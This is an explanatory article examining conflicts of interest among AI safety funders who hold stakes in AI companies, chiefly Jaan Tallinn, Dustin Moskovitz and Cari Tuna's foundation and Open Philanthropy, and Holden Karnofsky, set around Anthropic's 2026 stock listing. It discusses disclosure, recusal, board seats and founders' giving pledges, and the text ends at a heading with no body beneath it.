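# AI safety funders with stakes in AI companies: Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn

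## Who holds what, and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because systems escape human control. A few wealthy donors fund much of the field's nonprofit work, and some of them were also early investors in the companies that build the most advanced systems. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped start Skype, owned part of DeepMind and later led the first large funding round of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round. Holden Karnofsky, who for years ran the organisation that advises Moskovitz on his giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and holdings that date from its first months are now worth billions of dollars.

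### The people and their giving

Tallinn has funded AI safety projects for many years. He co-founded two organisations that study or campaign on catastrophic risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant process in which several evaluators assess applications and recommend how to divide the money. According to *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026), he told the BBC in December 2026 that AI training should stop.

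Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give together. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and relies largely on advice from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, and Open Philanthropy's short biography *Dustin Moskovitz* lists him as a board member and the couple as its main funders. They have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna. That total includes other causes, such as global health and scientific research, so the AI safety share is smaller. They began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field was tiny. In 2025, Coefficient Giving also directed over $200 million from other donors across all causes.

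The New York Times calls Moskovitz the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits in an article of 19 November 2026 (excerpted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). Tallinn therefore gives them less than Moskovitz does, though he is still among the field's main individual donors.

Karnofsky's influence, by contrast, came from advising on other people's money. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it while it became the field's main grantmaker. He joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

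| Person | Tie to AI companies | Tie to AI safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Early investor and board member at DeepMind; led Anthropic's Series A and took part in its Series B | Gives his own money, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Invested in Anthropic's Series A; Moskovitz was a board observer there | Founders of Good Ventures and main funders of Coefficient Giving |
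| Holden Karnofsky | Joined OpenAI's board in 2017; married to Anthropic's president; joined Anthropic's staff in 2025 | Co-founder and long-time head of Open Philanthropy |

### The investments in order

Tallinn's stake in DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was the earliest of these holdings. He was an early backer and sat on the company's board. His ownership ended when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

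Seven years later Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI with several colleagues, was looking for money for a new company. He approached Tallinn among others in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language article based on Forbes reporting. On 28 May Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, a young company's first large sale of shares to outside investors. Tallinn led the round, which normally means negotiating the terms for the other investors, largely because he hoped to influence how the company handled safety. Moskovitz took part, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The announcement does not list how much each investor contributed. Anthropic planned to spend the money on computing-heavy research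 into large AI systems that people can steer and interpret, so the investors were paying to build such systems as well as to make them safe.

The Series B followed in April 2022 and was nearly five times as large, at $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. He was also a large donor to AI safety causes at the time. FTX collapsed that November. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. The company's list of participants does not include Moskovitz.

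### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy supported OpenAI with a grant, though critics often mention it alongside these purchases of shares. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years, $30 million in total, to use as it saw fit. The grant carried no shares and no claim on future profits, so a rise in OpenAI's value would not bring the donors any money.

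Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Karnofsky, who took on oversight of OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit the office about once a week. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. The grant announcement also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI.

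The sum was very large for the field at the time. Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a critic of the decision, counted it as bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he also argued that the deal was really an exchange of reputation, in which OpenAI gained the endorsement of a respected safety funder and the funder tied its own reputation to OpenAI. Hoffman inferred this motive from the terms of the deal, and the inference is open to dispute. Still, a funder that has publicly backed a company has some reason to want that judgment to look good later, and a list of shareholdings would miss this interest.

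### What the Anthropic stakes are worth

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above its advertised range of $70 to $78, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and seven companies, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the same price. According to *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at that price. By 20 November the underwriting banks had bought extra shares, which took the public offering to $93.5 billion.

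Published valuations of Anthropic for the days that followed differ by about half a trillion dollars, mostly because they count different numbers of shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, valued the company at around $1.1 trillion on the afternoon of 20 November, when the shares were at about $85. The shares closed that day at $88.91, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, gives $1.6 trillion. The higher figure is "fully diluted", meaning that it includes shares that will be created if employees and others exercise their rights to them. Dividing each value by its share price gives about 18 billion shares for the higher figure and 13 billion for the lower, so the lower one almost certainly counts only shares already issued.

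Public records don't show how much of this belongs to Tallinn or to the nonprofit that now holds Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake. US rules require a prospectus to list a company's directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Anthropic is so large that an investor could hold tens of billions of dollars of its stock and stay below 5%. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives holdings from the final prospectus of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, before counting the banks' extra shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that no venture capital firm owns more than 5%.

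Only outside estimates are available. The New York Times wrote on 19 November that the stake Moskovitz and Tuna had held would be worth billions of dollars. Forbes.kz reported ten days later that Anthropic had made Tallinn a billionaire. A small percentage of the company would be enough for either estimate. Anthropic issued new shares in every later funding round, which reduced the first investors' percentages, but at a company value of $1.1 trillion, 0.1% is worth $1.1 billion.

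Such a holding gives its owner little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which opened the listing process, a company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so its governance rests partly on the idea that people without shares are better placed to oversee certain decisions.

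### Conflict of interest, bias and corruption

The most widely used definition comes from medicine, where some doctors run drug trials for companies that pay them. *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*, a 2009 report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence "professional judgment or actions regarding a primary interest". The primary interest is what the person's role exists to serve, such as the welfare of patients. Secondary interests include money, career advancement and favours to family or friends. These are usually acceptable in themselves, but they become a problem when they gain too much weight in a decision that should rest on the primary interest.

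For an AI safety funder, the primary interest is reducing the risks from AI, and the secondary interest might be the value of Anthropic shares or the success of a spouse's company. Ordinary grants can easily involve both interests. Tuna says Coefficient Giving supports, among other things, tests of dangerous capabilities in leading AI systems, journalism about AI development, and policy think tanks. People funded by such grants may criticise Anthropic or call for laws that would cost it money.

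Suppose a grantmaker who owns Anthropic shares receives an application from a group campaigning for a halt to AI training. The grantmaker has a conflict of interest as soon as the application arrives, even if they go on to judge it fairly and fund it. They are biased if the shares lead them to underrate the proposal without noticing, and corrupt if they knowingly reject it to protect the shares. Facts about a funder's holdings and relationships are enough to establish a conflict of interest, but a charge of bias needs evidence about decisions, and a charge of corruption also needs evidence about intent.

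The medical definition fits the staff of an organisation like Open Philanthropy, whose job is to advise others on where money will do most good, more clearly than it fits private donors, where its use is debatable. Unlike a doctor, who owes duties to patients, Tallinn is giving away his own money and could lawfully spend it all on himself, so one might say that he has no professional judgment to compromise. This is a fair point about legal duty, but it does not fully excuse the donors. They present their grants as serving the public, and in a field with so few large funders, a refusal from one of them can decide whether a project exists.

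The Institute of Medicine also treated conflicts as a matter of degree. A conflict is more severe when the secondary interest is more valuable, when the person has more discretion, and when a bad decision would do more harm. For AI safety funders, the severity depends largely on who owns the shares.

The simplest case is a stake that the funder owns personally. When Anthropic's valuation rises, Tallinn becomes richer, and he can do what he likes with the gain, including giving it away.

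A person can also have a stake through a spouse. Karnofsky was still leading Open Philanthropy in 2021 when his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Each of the seven co-founders held between 237 and 241 million shares after the listing, worth about $20 billion at the price on 20 November 2026, and each had sold about $280 million of stock in the offering. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge is not legally binding, and if Daniela Amodei keeps it in full she will still have roughly $4 billion at that price. Unlike someone who holds shares through a fund, a founder's spouse also cares about the company because it is their partner's life's work.

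Shares held by a nonprofit are harder to classify. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, so neither of them will profit personally from a sale. The Center for Emerging Risk Research was already a nonprofit when it bought its shares. Nobody's private fortune depends on shares held by a nonprofit, but the nonprofit's future budget may, along with the salaries and plans of the people who run it and the groups it supports. A fall in Anthropic's share price would leave less money for grants, including grants to Anthropic's critics.

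Holdings of this last kind may soon outweigh everything that safety donors have given so far. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the co-founders' pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, about twenty times what Moskovitz and Tuna have given to all causes through Good Ventures. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The founders have not committed the pledged money to AI safety in particular, but any of it that reaches the field will come from people whose wealth comes from a company the field is meant to scrutinise.

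## Investing in AI companies in order to influence them

Jaan Tallinn invests in AI companies even though he believes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. His concern dates to a four-hour meeting in March 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was already warning about the danger. Tallinn later invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, hoping to steer AI towards safety, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, an April 2023 interview.

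He has defended this policy in three ways, each of which depends on different assumptions. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". This argument depends on the company raising the money whether or not he invests, and on whoever took his place caring less about safety. If both assumptions hold, his investment adds almost nothing to the company's budget and gives it a more careful shareholder.

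Tallinn also hoped to influence the companies he invested in. An investor can talk to the founders, hear about plans early and sometimes help choose a director. At Anthropic, Tallinn wanted a director who was "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Investing for influence only reduces risk if the founders listen and change what they do.

Tallinn also justifies his investments by how he uses the profits. In a 2025 online forum discussion, he described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He reasoned that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly. AI shares would probably do well in that case, so they act like insurance, paying out when the danger is greatest. This works only if he can sell the shares in time and the projects he funds outweigh any harm from the investment.

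### Whether Anthropic needed the money

Tallinn made his forum comments in reply to an essay by Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, who criticised safety-minded donors and researchers for supporting Anthropic. Ellen thought the company would have found it harder to start up without Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn disagreed, saying that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds and that several other companies started by former OpenAI staff had relied on venture capital. He added that Anthropic might even have got a better price for its shares elsewhere. Ellen then accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

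Anthropic's early funding rounds only partly support Tallinn's view. Eric Schmidt invested in the first, so interest went beyond the usual AI safety donors. But FTX, whose head also gave to AI safety causes, bought about $500 million of the $580 million in shares sold in the second. Most of the company's early money therefore came from people with an interest in safety. Google's $300 million investment, which Semafor described as recent in April 2023, came after ChatGPT had made investors much keener on AI.

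Tallinn believes that Anthropic's first rounds included little venture capital because the founders did not want investors' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. If he is right, the makeup of those rounds reflects whom the founders preferred and is weak evidence of who else would have invested. Tallinn would also have offered them money without that pressure for profit, which an ordinary venture capitalist could not, even if the sum itself was easy to replace.

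### Why displacement and influence conflict

An investor can displace other investors only if they are ready to step in. Influence is easiest to get when they aren't, because founders who can easily raise the same money elsewhere have little financial reason to accept an investor's demands. When an investor is hard to replace, the founders have to take its demands seriously, but its money also lets the company do things it otherwise couldn't.

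The conflict is sharpest in an early funding round. Few people may be willing to back a company with no product, so each investor can ask for more, but a refusal could also delay the company, shrink it or stop it from starting. Once the company has large revenues and many willing investors, one more investor's money and opinions make little difference to it.

An investor can escape this dilemma if the founders listen to him for reasons other than money. They may share his worries, respect his judgement or want his approval. This is plausible in Tallinn's case, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. But he might have had much of this influence without buying shares, because it rests on goodwill. Semafor reports that he offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met regularly with Dario Amodei and others there, although he never put money into OpenAI. Kahn (2020),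 in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, calls him an early backer of OpenAI, which conflicts with Semafor's later and more detailed account.

The displacement argument has another weakness, which Tallinn acknowledged. He said that criticism of his investments was fair under functional decision theory, a term he uses loosely to mean judging a policy by what happens when everyone who thinks alike follows it. Suppose that five safety-minded donors each invest because the other four would make up the difference if they didn't. Even if each is right, the five together may be the reason that the company exists. An investor who considers whether someone else would have provided the money should therefore also consider whether it would have come from another safety donor making the same calculation.

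### A worked example

Suppose an investor puts $20 million into an AI company's early round, with a 90% chance that others would otherwise have supplied the whole sum and a 10% chance that nobody would have. The investment then adds an expected $2 million to the company's capital. If the shares rise a hundredfold, the investor has $2 billion to spend on safety, or $1,000 for each dollar of expected extra capital.

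If the chance of replacement is 30%, the expected extra capital rises to $14 million. The investor still ends up with $2 billion, but that is now only about $143 per dollar of extra capital.

A hundredfold gain is realistic for an early Anthropic investor. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk and turned down an invitation to invest, says the first round valued the company at $1 billion. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.1 trillion, investors whose share of the company had been diluted by 90% would still have made more than a hundred times their money.

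Nobody could have counted on such a gain in 2021, though, so a fair test of the decision has to include the chance of failure. If the shares had a one-in-ten chance of the hundredfold gain and were otherwise worthless, as in the last column of the table, the expected proceeds would be $200 million.

| Chance that others would have paid | Expected extra capital for the company | Safety money per extra dollar, if the gain is certain | Safety money per extra dollar, if the gain has a 10% chance |
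|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2 million | $1,000 | $100 |
| 30% | $14 million | about $143 | about $14 |

Fourteen dollars of safety work for each dollar of AI development may still seem like a good trade. One participant in the 2025 forum discussions put yearly investment in AI at over $600 billion and safety spending at under $0.2 billion. At that ratio of 3,000 to one, a dollar increases safety spending by a far larger percentage than it increases AI investment. If the effect of money depends on its share of the total, investing looks like the right choice in every cell of the table.

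However, early money for a new AI company is different from an average dollar of AI spending. At 30%, the funding gap would probably have stayed open, and the company might have started late or not at all. The investor is then partly responsible for everything the company goes on to do, and $14 million badly understates that responsibility. They also need to argue that the company's existence is a good thing, whereas at 90% they could say that it would have existed anyway.

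Tallinn saw this problem when he invested. He told Semafor that he was glad to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor could speed up the race. The calculation omits this risk and the credibility that a well-known safety donor lends to a company, which can help it hire researchers who would hesitate to join an ordinary AI startup. Tallinn thinks it's plausible that investors with his reputation helped Anthropic's early recruiting, though he isn't sure.

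Anthropic does its own safety research, and a less careful company might have hired the same people. Both points favour investing. But a donor could instead have given the $20 million to safety groups in 2021, when the field was smaller and had less money. Tallinn accepts that nobody can be confident whether such investments do more good than harm, and says his grant advisers often debate the question.

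### Getting the money out in time

A practical problem with the proceeds argument is that owners of shares in a private company often cannot sell them. Tallinn conceded in 2025 that this was a big constraint on his giving. He said his policy of investing and redistributing "does not work too well" if AI advances very fast. This weakens the case for holding AI shares as insurance, because their value may rise fastest when there is the least time to sell them and spend the money.

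Tallinn's donations up to that point are weak evidence of how much he had gained from Anthropic. Ellen noted that grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund had grown from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and asked why the fund's evaluators still could not make every grant they wanted. Tallinn blamed the difficulty of selling assets and the price of cryptocurrency, and said that about half of his giving did not appear in the fund's figures. He had told Kahn in 2020 that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, so his grants could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI companies.

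Anthropic's listing in November 2026 makes its shares much easier to sell, though early investors in a newly listed company often have to wait some months before selling. It is not publicly known whether Tallinn has sold any of his shares or when he plans to. The argument that the proceeds can fund safety work will be easier to judge once he sells. If he spends billions on safety while the money can still make a difference, he will have a strong case that holding the shares was worthwhile.

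### What influence he had

Tallinn owned about 1% of DeepMind and had a seat on its board. The seat gave him a real opportunity to influence the company, since directors can question managers and vote on major decisions, but it is not publicly known whether he changed any decision there. His stake could not by itself have stopped the sale to Google, and investors who buy shares to influence a startup can lose that influence when the company is sold.

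According to Semafor, Tallinn did not take a seat on Anthropic's board himself but argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had once run Yudkowsky's institute. Muehlhauser joined the board and stayed until 2024. The appointment is the clearest known result of Tallinn's investment, since directors can affect how a company is run. But there is no public record of Anthropic changing a training run or product release because of Tallinn or Muehlhauser.

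Semafor also reports that Tallinn thinks Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. This is evidence that the company was cautious, but it does not show that investors were the cause, because the founders had their own reasons to care about safety.

Smaller investors probably had even less say. Dai remembers being invited to invest through a separate legal entity that pooled several people's money. The entity's manager would have held the votes, and Dai did not know the manager as someone very concerned about AI risk. He had wondered whether Anthropic was inviting people like him so that they could hold it to account, but the lack of voting rights made him doubt it. Such arrangements are common among startups, as he acknowledged, so they are weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

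The founders' majority of the shareholder vote is also far larger than their share of the company. In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* that Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the business and that Anthropic was preparing shares with extra votes for the founders. Tallinn seems to see power over AI as very concentrated. Weinberg recounts in *Anthropic's Elevator Problem* that Tallinn, on a 2026 podcast, quoted a friend's remark that the future will be decided by people who could "fit in an elevator".

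A gift for a specific purpose may influence a company more than owning shares does. In 2018 and 2020 Tallinn gave cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 at the time to Faculty AI, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. The money was for safety research, such as making AI decisions easier to explain. Faculty's chief executive told Kahn that it had helped the company hire several safety experts. That is a more specific result than any known from DeepMind or Anthropic, although the claim comes from the recipient. Tallinn also had a financial interest in Faculty, because his investment firm owned just under 9% of it.

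### "Plan A failed"

By April 2023 Tallinn had become pessimistic about influencing companies from the inside. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Tallinn supported the letter, but Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded did not sign it. He complained that people at these companies were worried in private but avoided public steps that would address the problem. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, said the company's policy is not to sign petitions.

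The companies' refusal to sign one letter is weak evidence that Tallinn had no influence, since he could have affected many smaller decisions. Still, a pause was what he most wanted from them then, and they did not agree to it. He still called Anthropic "way more safety conscious" than the other AI companies he had seen, but he was unsure whether it should be building such dangerous systems, and added, "I'm not sure if anyone should be."

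His defence of the investments changed after this. He explained his policy in the 2025 forum discussion by saying that AI founders could raise money without him, that his giving depended on his wealth, and that faster AI progress made his giving more necessary. None of these arguments requires an investor to influence anyone, so they could justify the policy despite the failure of the plan he had described to Semafor.

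Tallinn now looks mainly to governments to reduce the risk. In 2023 he wanted them to cap the computing power that companies can use to train new models. In 2025 he backed a public call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. In December 2026 he went further and called for a halt to AI training. According to Dina, he expects "extinction in the next few years" if humans do not keep control of AI, though he would let people keep using existing models during the halt. He welcomed the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, a kind of restraint he had once hoped investors could persuade AI companies to exercise themselves.

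### Investment as endorsement

Ellen's main objection was that when a prominent safety donor invests in an AI company, people can reasonably take it as a sign that he approves of the company's existence. Investing can also make it socially harder to criticise the company later. This objection would apply even if Tallinn's money had made no difference to Anthropic's budget. Ellen asked whether Tallinn had backed startups that he thought might do more harm than good because he assumed venture capitalists would fund them anyway. If so, Ellen suggested, he could publish his concerns before investing, so that engineers considering a job there would know what to watch for.

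Tallinn agreed that an investment can signal approval. He said this had given him pause at the time, and he had discussed it on a call with Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. But when he tried to imagine a world in which he had declined to invest, he said, "i don't see it being obviously better". He also said that investors very rarely worry that a startup might be harmful overall. He could not remember a single case outside AI, and he thought this lack of concern explained why so many venture capitalists dismiss the risks of AI.

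Dai had faced the same choice and decided not to invest. He did not want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were careful enough. He believed the company had invited people concerned about AI risk to invest partly because it wanted this kind of approval. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic.

Another participant told Dai that he could have invested and said publicly that it was not an endorsement. His money would have been tiny compared with Anthropic's other funding, and withholding it did not make the founders any poorer. A critic of this view replied that early investors matter more than later ones, and that much of Anthropic's first staff joined because safety-minded people seemed to approve of the company. The critic added that investors who speak badly of a company risk losing their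 place in its next funding round. The claim about staff is the most important, because a disclaimer would do little to offset an investment's effect on hiring. Researchers deciding where to work may notice who invested without reading what the investor wrote about it. But nobody has measured how many joined Anthropic for this reason.

Tallinn's record is evidence against the idea that investing silences people. He publicly questioned whether Anthropic should be building its models less than two years after leading its first round, and he now calls for a halt that would probably lower the value of his shares. But he was already rich and well known, so he had less to lose by annoying a company than an investor who depended on access to its next deal. He also made both of his known purchases of Anthropic shares before he criticised the company in the Semafor interview, so they don't show whether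 Anthropic would have let an open critic invest.

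## Disclosure, recusal and giving the shares away

Tallinn has mostly answered his critics by arguing that his investments do more good than harm. Holden Karnofsky and Dustin Moskovitz took steps to reduce their conflicts of interest. Karnofsky disclosed his wife's shares and gave up his control over grants, and Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave Anthropic shares to a nonprofit.

### Disclosure

Karnofsky was close to Anthropic's founders long before the company existed. Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that he and Dario Amodei had been roommates, and that he and Daniela Amodei lived with Dario while the couple was engaged. Open Philanthropy disclosed the engagement when it announced the OpenAI grant in 2017.

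The relationship statement soon became out of date. Daniela Amodei later joined OpenAI, and she and her brother both became vice presidents there while Karnofsky sat on the board. A critic raised this with him in an online forum in 2023, adding that Open Philanthropy had decided in 2017, under Karnofsky's leadership, to stop publishing most such statements.

By then Karnofsky had disclosed on his blog that his wife owned shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. He told the critic he planned to be "highly transparent" about the conflict. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning it if he wasn't sure the other person knew.

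He disclosed his wife's shares less consistently in writing. He left them out of one post because he expected readers to assume that she owned a lot of Anthropic equity. He later added them to the post and admitted that he should have included her OpenAI equity from the start. He declined to give the amounts, which he thought readers did not need.

The size of a stake affects how severe the conflict of interest is. Readers in 2023 could guess that a co-founder's stake was large, but they could not tell whether it was worth millions or hundreds of millions of dollars. They learned the size of the founders' Anthropic holdings only when the company went public and securities law required it to disclose them.

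Even full disclosure doesn't tell readers how far to discount what someone says. Karnofsky complained that people inferred from his marriage that he agreed with Anthropic on some issue, or approved of someone taking a job there, and said these inferences had been wrong more than once. He also said he was not claiming that the conflict had no effect on his views. Someone who knows about the marriage could therefore trust his arguments too much or too little.

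Disclosure helps grant applicants even less than it helps readers, who can at least ignore an argument from someone with a conflict. If a grantmaker turns down a good project because of their shares, disclosing the shares doesn't get the project funded.

### Recusal

Recusal, or stepping out of a decision, protects applicants better than disclosure because somebody else makes the choice. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, in the version on its website in 2025, required staff who investigated grants to list any relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their work. The list included relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and staff had to update it at least once a year.

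Open Philanthropy's lawyers then decided which conflicts needed action. For a mild conflict, the investigator might only have to tell the people approving the grant. For a more serious one, the lawyers could ask an independent reviewer to assess the proposal or remove the investigator from it. One example in the policy was a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Karnofsky was in roughly that position once his wife, Daniela Amodei, became a vice president at OpenAI, though it is unclear which rules applied to him then.

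The lawyers' choice depended partly on whether a suitable replacement was available. This rule is sensible for most grants but works less well in a small field where many experts know each other. The people best able to judge an AI safety proposal may all have friends or former colleagues at Anthropic, which would have given Open Philanthropy more reason to accept disclosure and leave the original investigator in charge.

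Staff also could not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, or trade on confidential information. These rules stop a grantmaker from using inside knowledge to make money. They do less about shares someone already owns, and a trading ban could prevent them from selling those shares.

Coefficient Giving's current *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps most of these rules. Both public summaries deal with staff, and neither has a rule about the main donors' investments. This is a large gap, because Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of the money and both have sat on the organisation's board. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz trust the judgement of expert grantmakers, which should reduce the influence of the couple's investments on individual grants. But this depends on the donors continuing to defer, and staff may guess what the donors would prefer without being told.

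Recusal was also difficult for Karnofsky because he ran the organisation, so any colleague who took over a grant decision would have worked for him. After 2021, Anthropic also had an interest in a large part of AI safety funding, from research on dangerous capabilities to campaigns for new laws. Stepping out of every decision that could affect the company would have left him little role in Open Philanthropy's AI safety work.

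Karnofsky withdrew in stages instead. In 2023 he took leave to work directly on AI safety, starting with safety standards that companies would adopt voluntarily and governments might later enforce. His critic on the forum objected that AI companies could use voluntary standards to look responsible and avoid regulation, and that his financial interest might unconsciously bias him towards such standards. Karnofsky replied that he was only giving informal advice for the time being, might never take a role with formal powers, and was willing to drop the subject if the conflict proved too serious. He added that employees of AI companies, whose conflicts were more direct than his, would also be advising on the standards.

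In 2024 Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He said Open Philanthropy would benefit from "less ambiguity" about his part in its funding decisions, especially because of his marriage. His new job gave him no authority over grants, which removed the most serious problem, since applicants no longer had to worry that the husband of Anthropic's president was deciding whether to fund them. He could still influence the policy debate through his arguments and advice while his wife owned shares.

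Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman in February. He reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models. People who deal with him can now see that he works for the company. He also has a more direct say in its safety rules than he did as a funder or scholar, and strict rules could lower the value of his wife's shares.

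### Leaving Anthropic's board

Luke Muehlhauser worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy while sitting on the board of Anthropic, a company that AI policy could restrict. He resigned from the board in 2024, saying that the seat conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy and with its policy advocacy.

Some observers thought he had made a mistake. One saw no reason why a director of Anthropic couldn't argue for strong regulation, and thought it reflected badly on the company if it saw this as a problem. Another said that Anthropic already supported most of the policy work Open Philanthropy funded, such as research on testing AI models. This critic also thought the board seat mattered more than his job at Open Philanthropy, which could easily have found someone with similar views to replace him.

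These critics understate the case for resigning. Directors owe a company loyalty and have to keep its secrets. A director who also funds policy groups may learn something about an unreleased model that bears on a law those groups are debating, and would then have to hide it from colleagues or breach a duty to the company. Grantees might also hesitate to criticise Anthropic in front of one of its directors.

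Still, when Muehlhauser resigned, safety funders lost the vote that Tallinn had argued for when he backed him for the board. The loss was limited because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to gain the right to fill the seat that July anyway. The trustees hold no financial interest in the company, so the choice passed to people with a weaker conflict of interest, though they were slow to name a successor.

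For similar reasons, Coefficient Giving now discourages its staff from joining the boards of nonprofits, particularly those of its grantees. It suggests that they instead become board observers, who can attend meetings but not vote. Moskovitz was a board observer at Anthropic. An observer has less power over a company than a director but still learns confidential information and builds relationships with its leaders, so some of the conflict of interest remains.

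### Pledging the shares

Daniela Amodei had promised to give away 80% of her equity by 2023, when Karnofsky said that the pledge covered her Anthropic shares but not her OpenAI ones, and that she might pledge more if there were a compelling reason. When Fortune (2026) reported the seven co-founders' pledges in January, Forbes estimated that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion. At Anthropic's listing price in November, each founder's pledged shares alone were worth about $16 billion.

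Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom. *TechCrunch* left the pledges out of its $156 billion estimate of the giving that could follow the listing. That estimate covers Anthropic's public benefit fund, shares pledged by other employees and the company's matching donations.

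The founders have a good practical reason to wait for now, because they agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, although some may become available after about six months. Each founder raised roughly $280 million in the offering, about 1.4% of what each still holds, so their interest in the company barely changed. What they do once the restrictions end will be much better evidence of how seriously they take the pledges.

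David Callahan, the editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, expects Anthropic's founders to give eventually but says that very rich people often give little at first, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. If most of the money arrives many years from now, the founders will still have a financial interest in Anthropic while safety funders and governments make some of their most important decisions about AI.

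Even a founder who is certain to keep the pledge would benefit from a higher share price, because it would raise the value of both the 20% the founder keeps and the 80% that goes to causes the founder cares about. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, which reduced the total value of the founders' pledges from about $150 billion to about $118 billion.

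The pledges could also create conflicts at the organisations that receive the money. Karnofsky led work on the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy announced in February 2026. It calls for outside bodies to review the company's safety claims and requires that they have no financial interest in Anthropic. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares can still depend on donations from people who do. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might do these reviews.

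METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has been stricter than this. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does take money from large AI companies, and the Center for AI Safety has no published policy on donations from their employees. Refusing such money protects a reviewer's independence, but only groups with other funders can afford to do it.

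### Why Daniela Amodei did not give up all her shares

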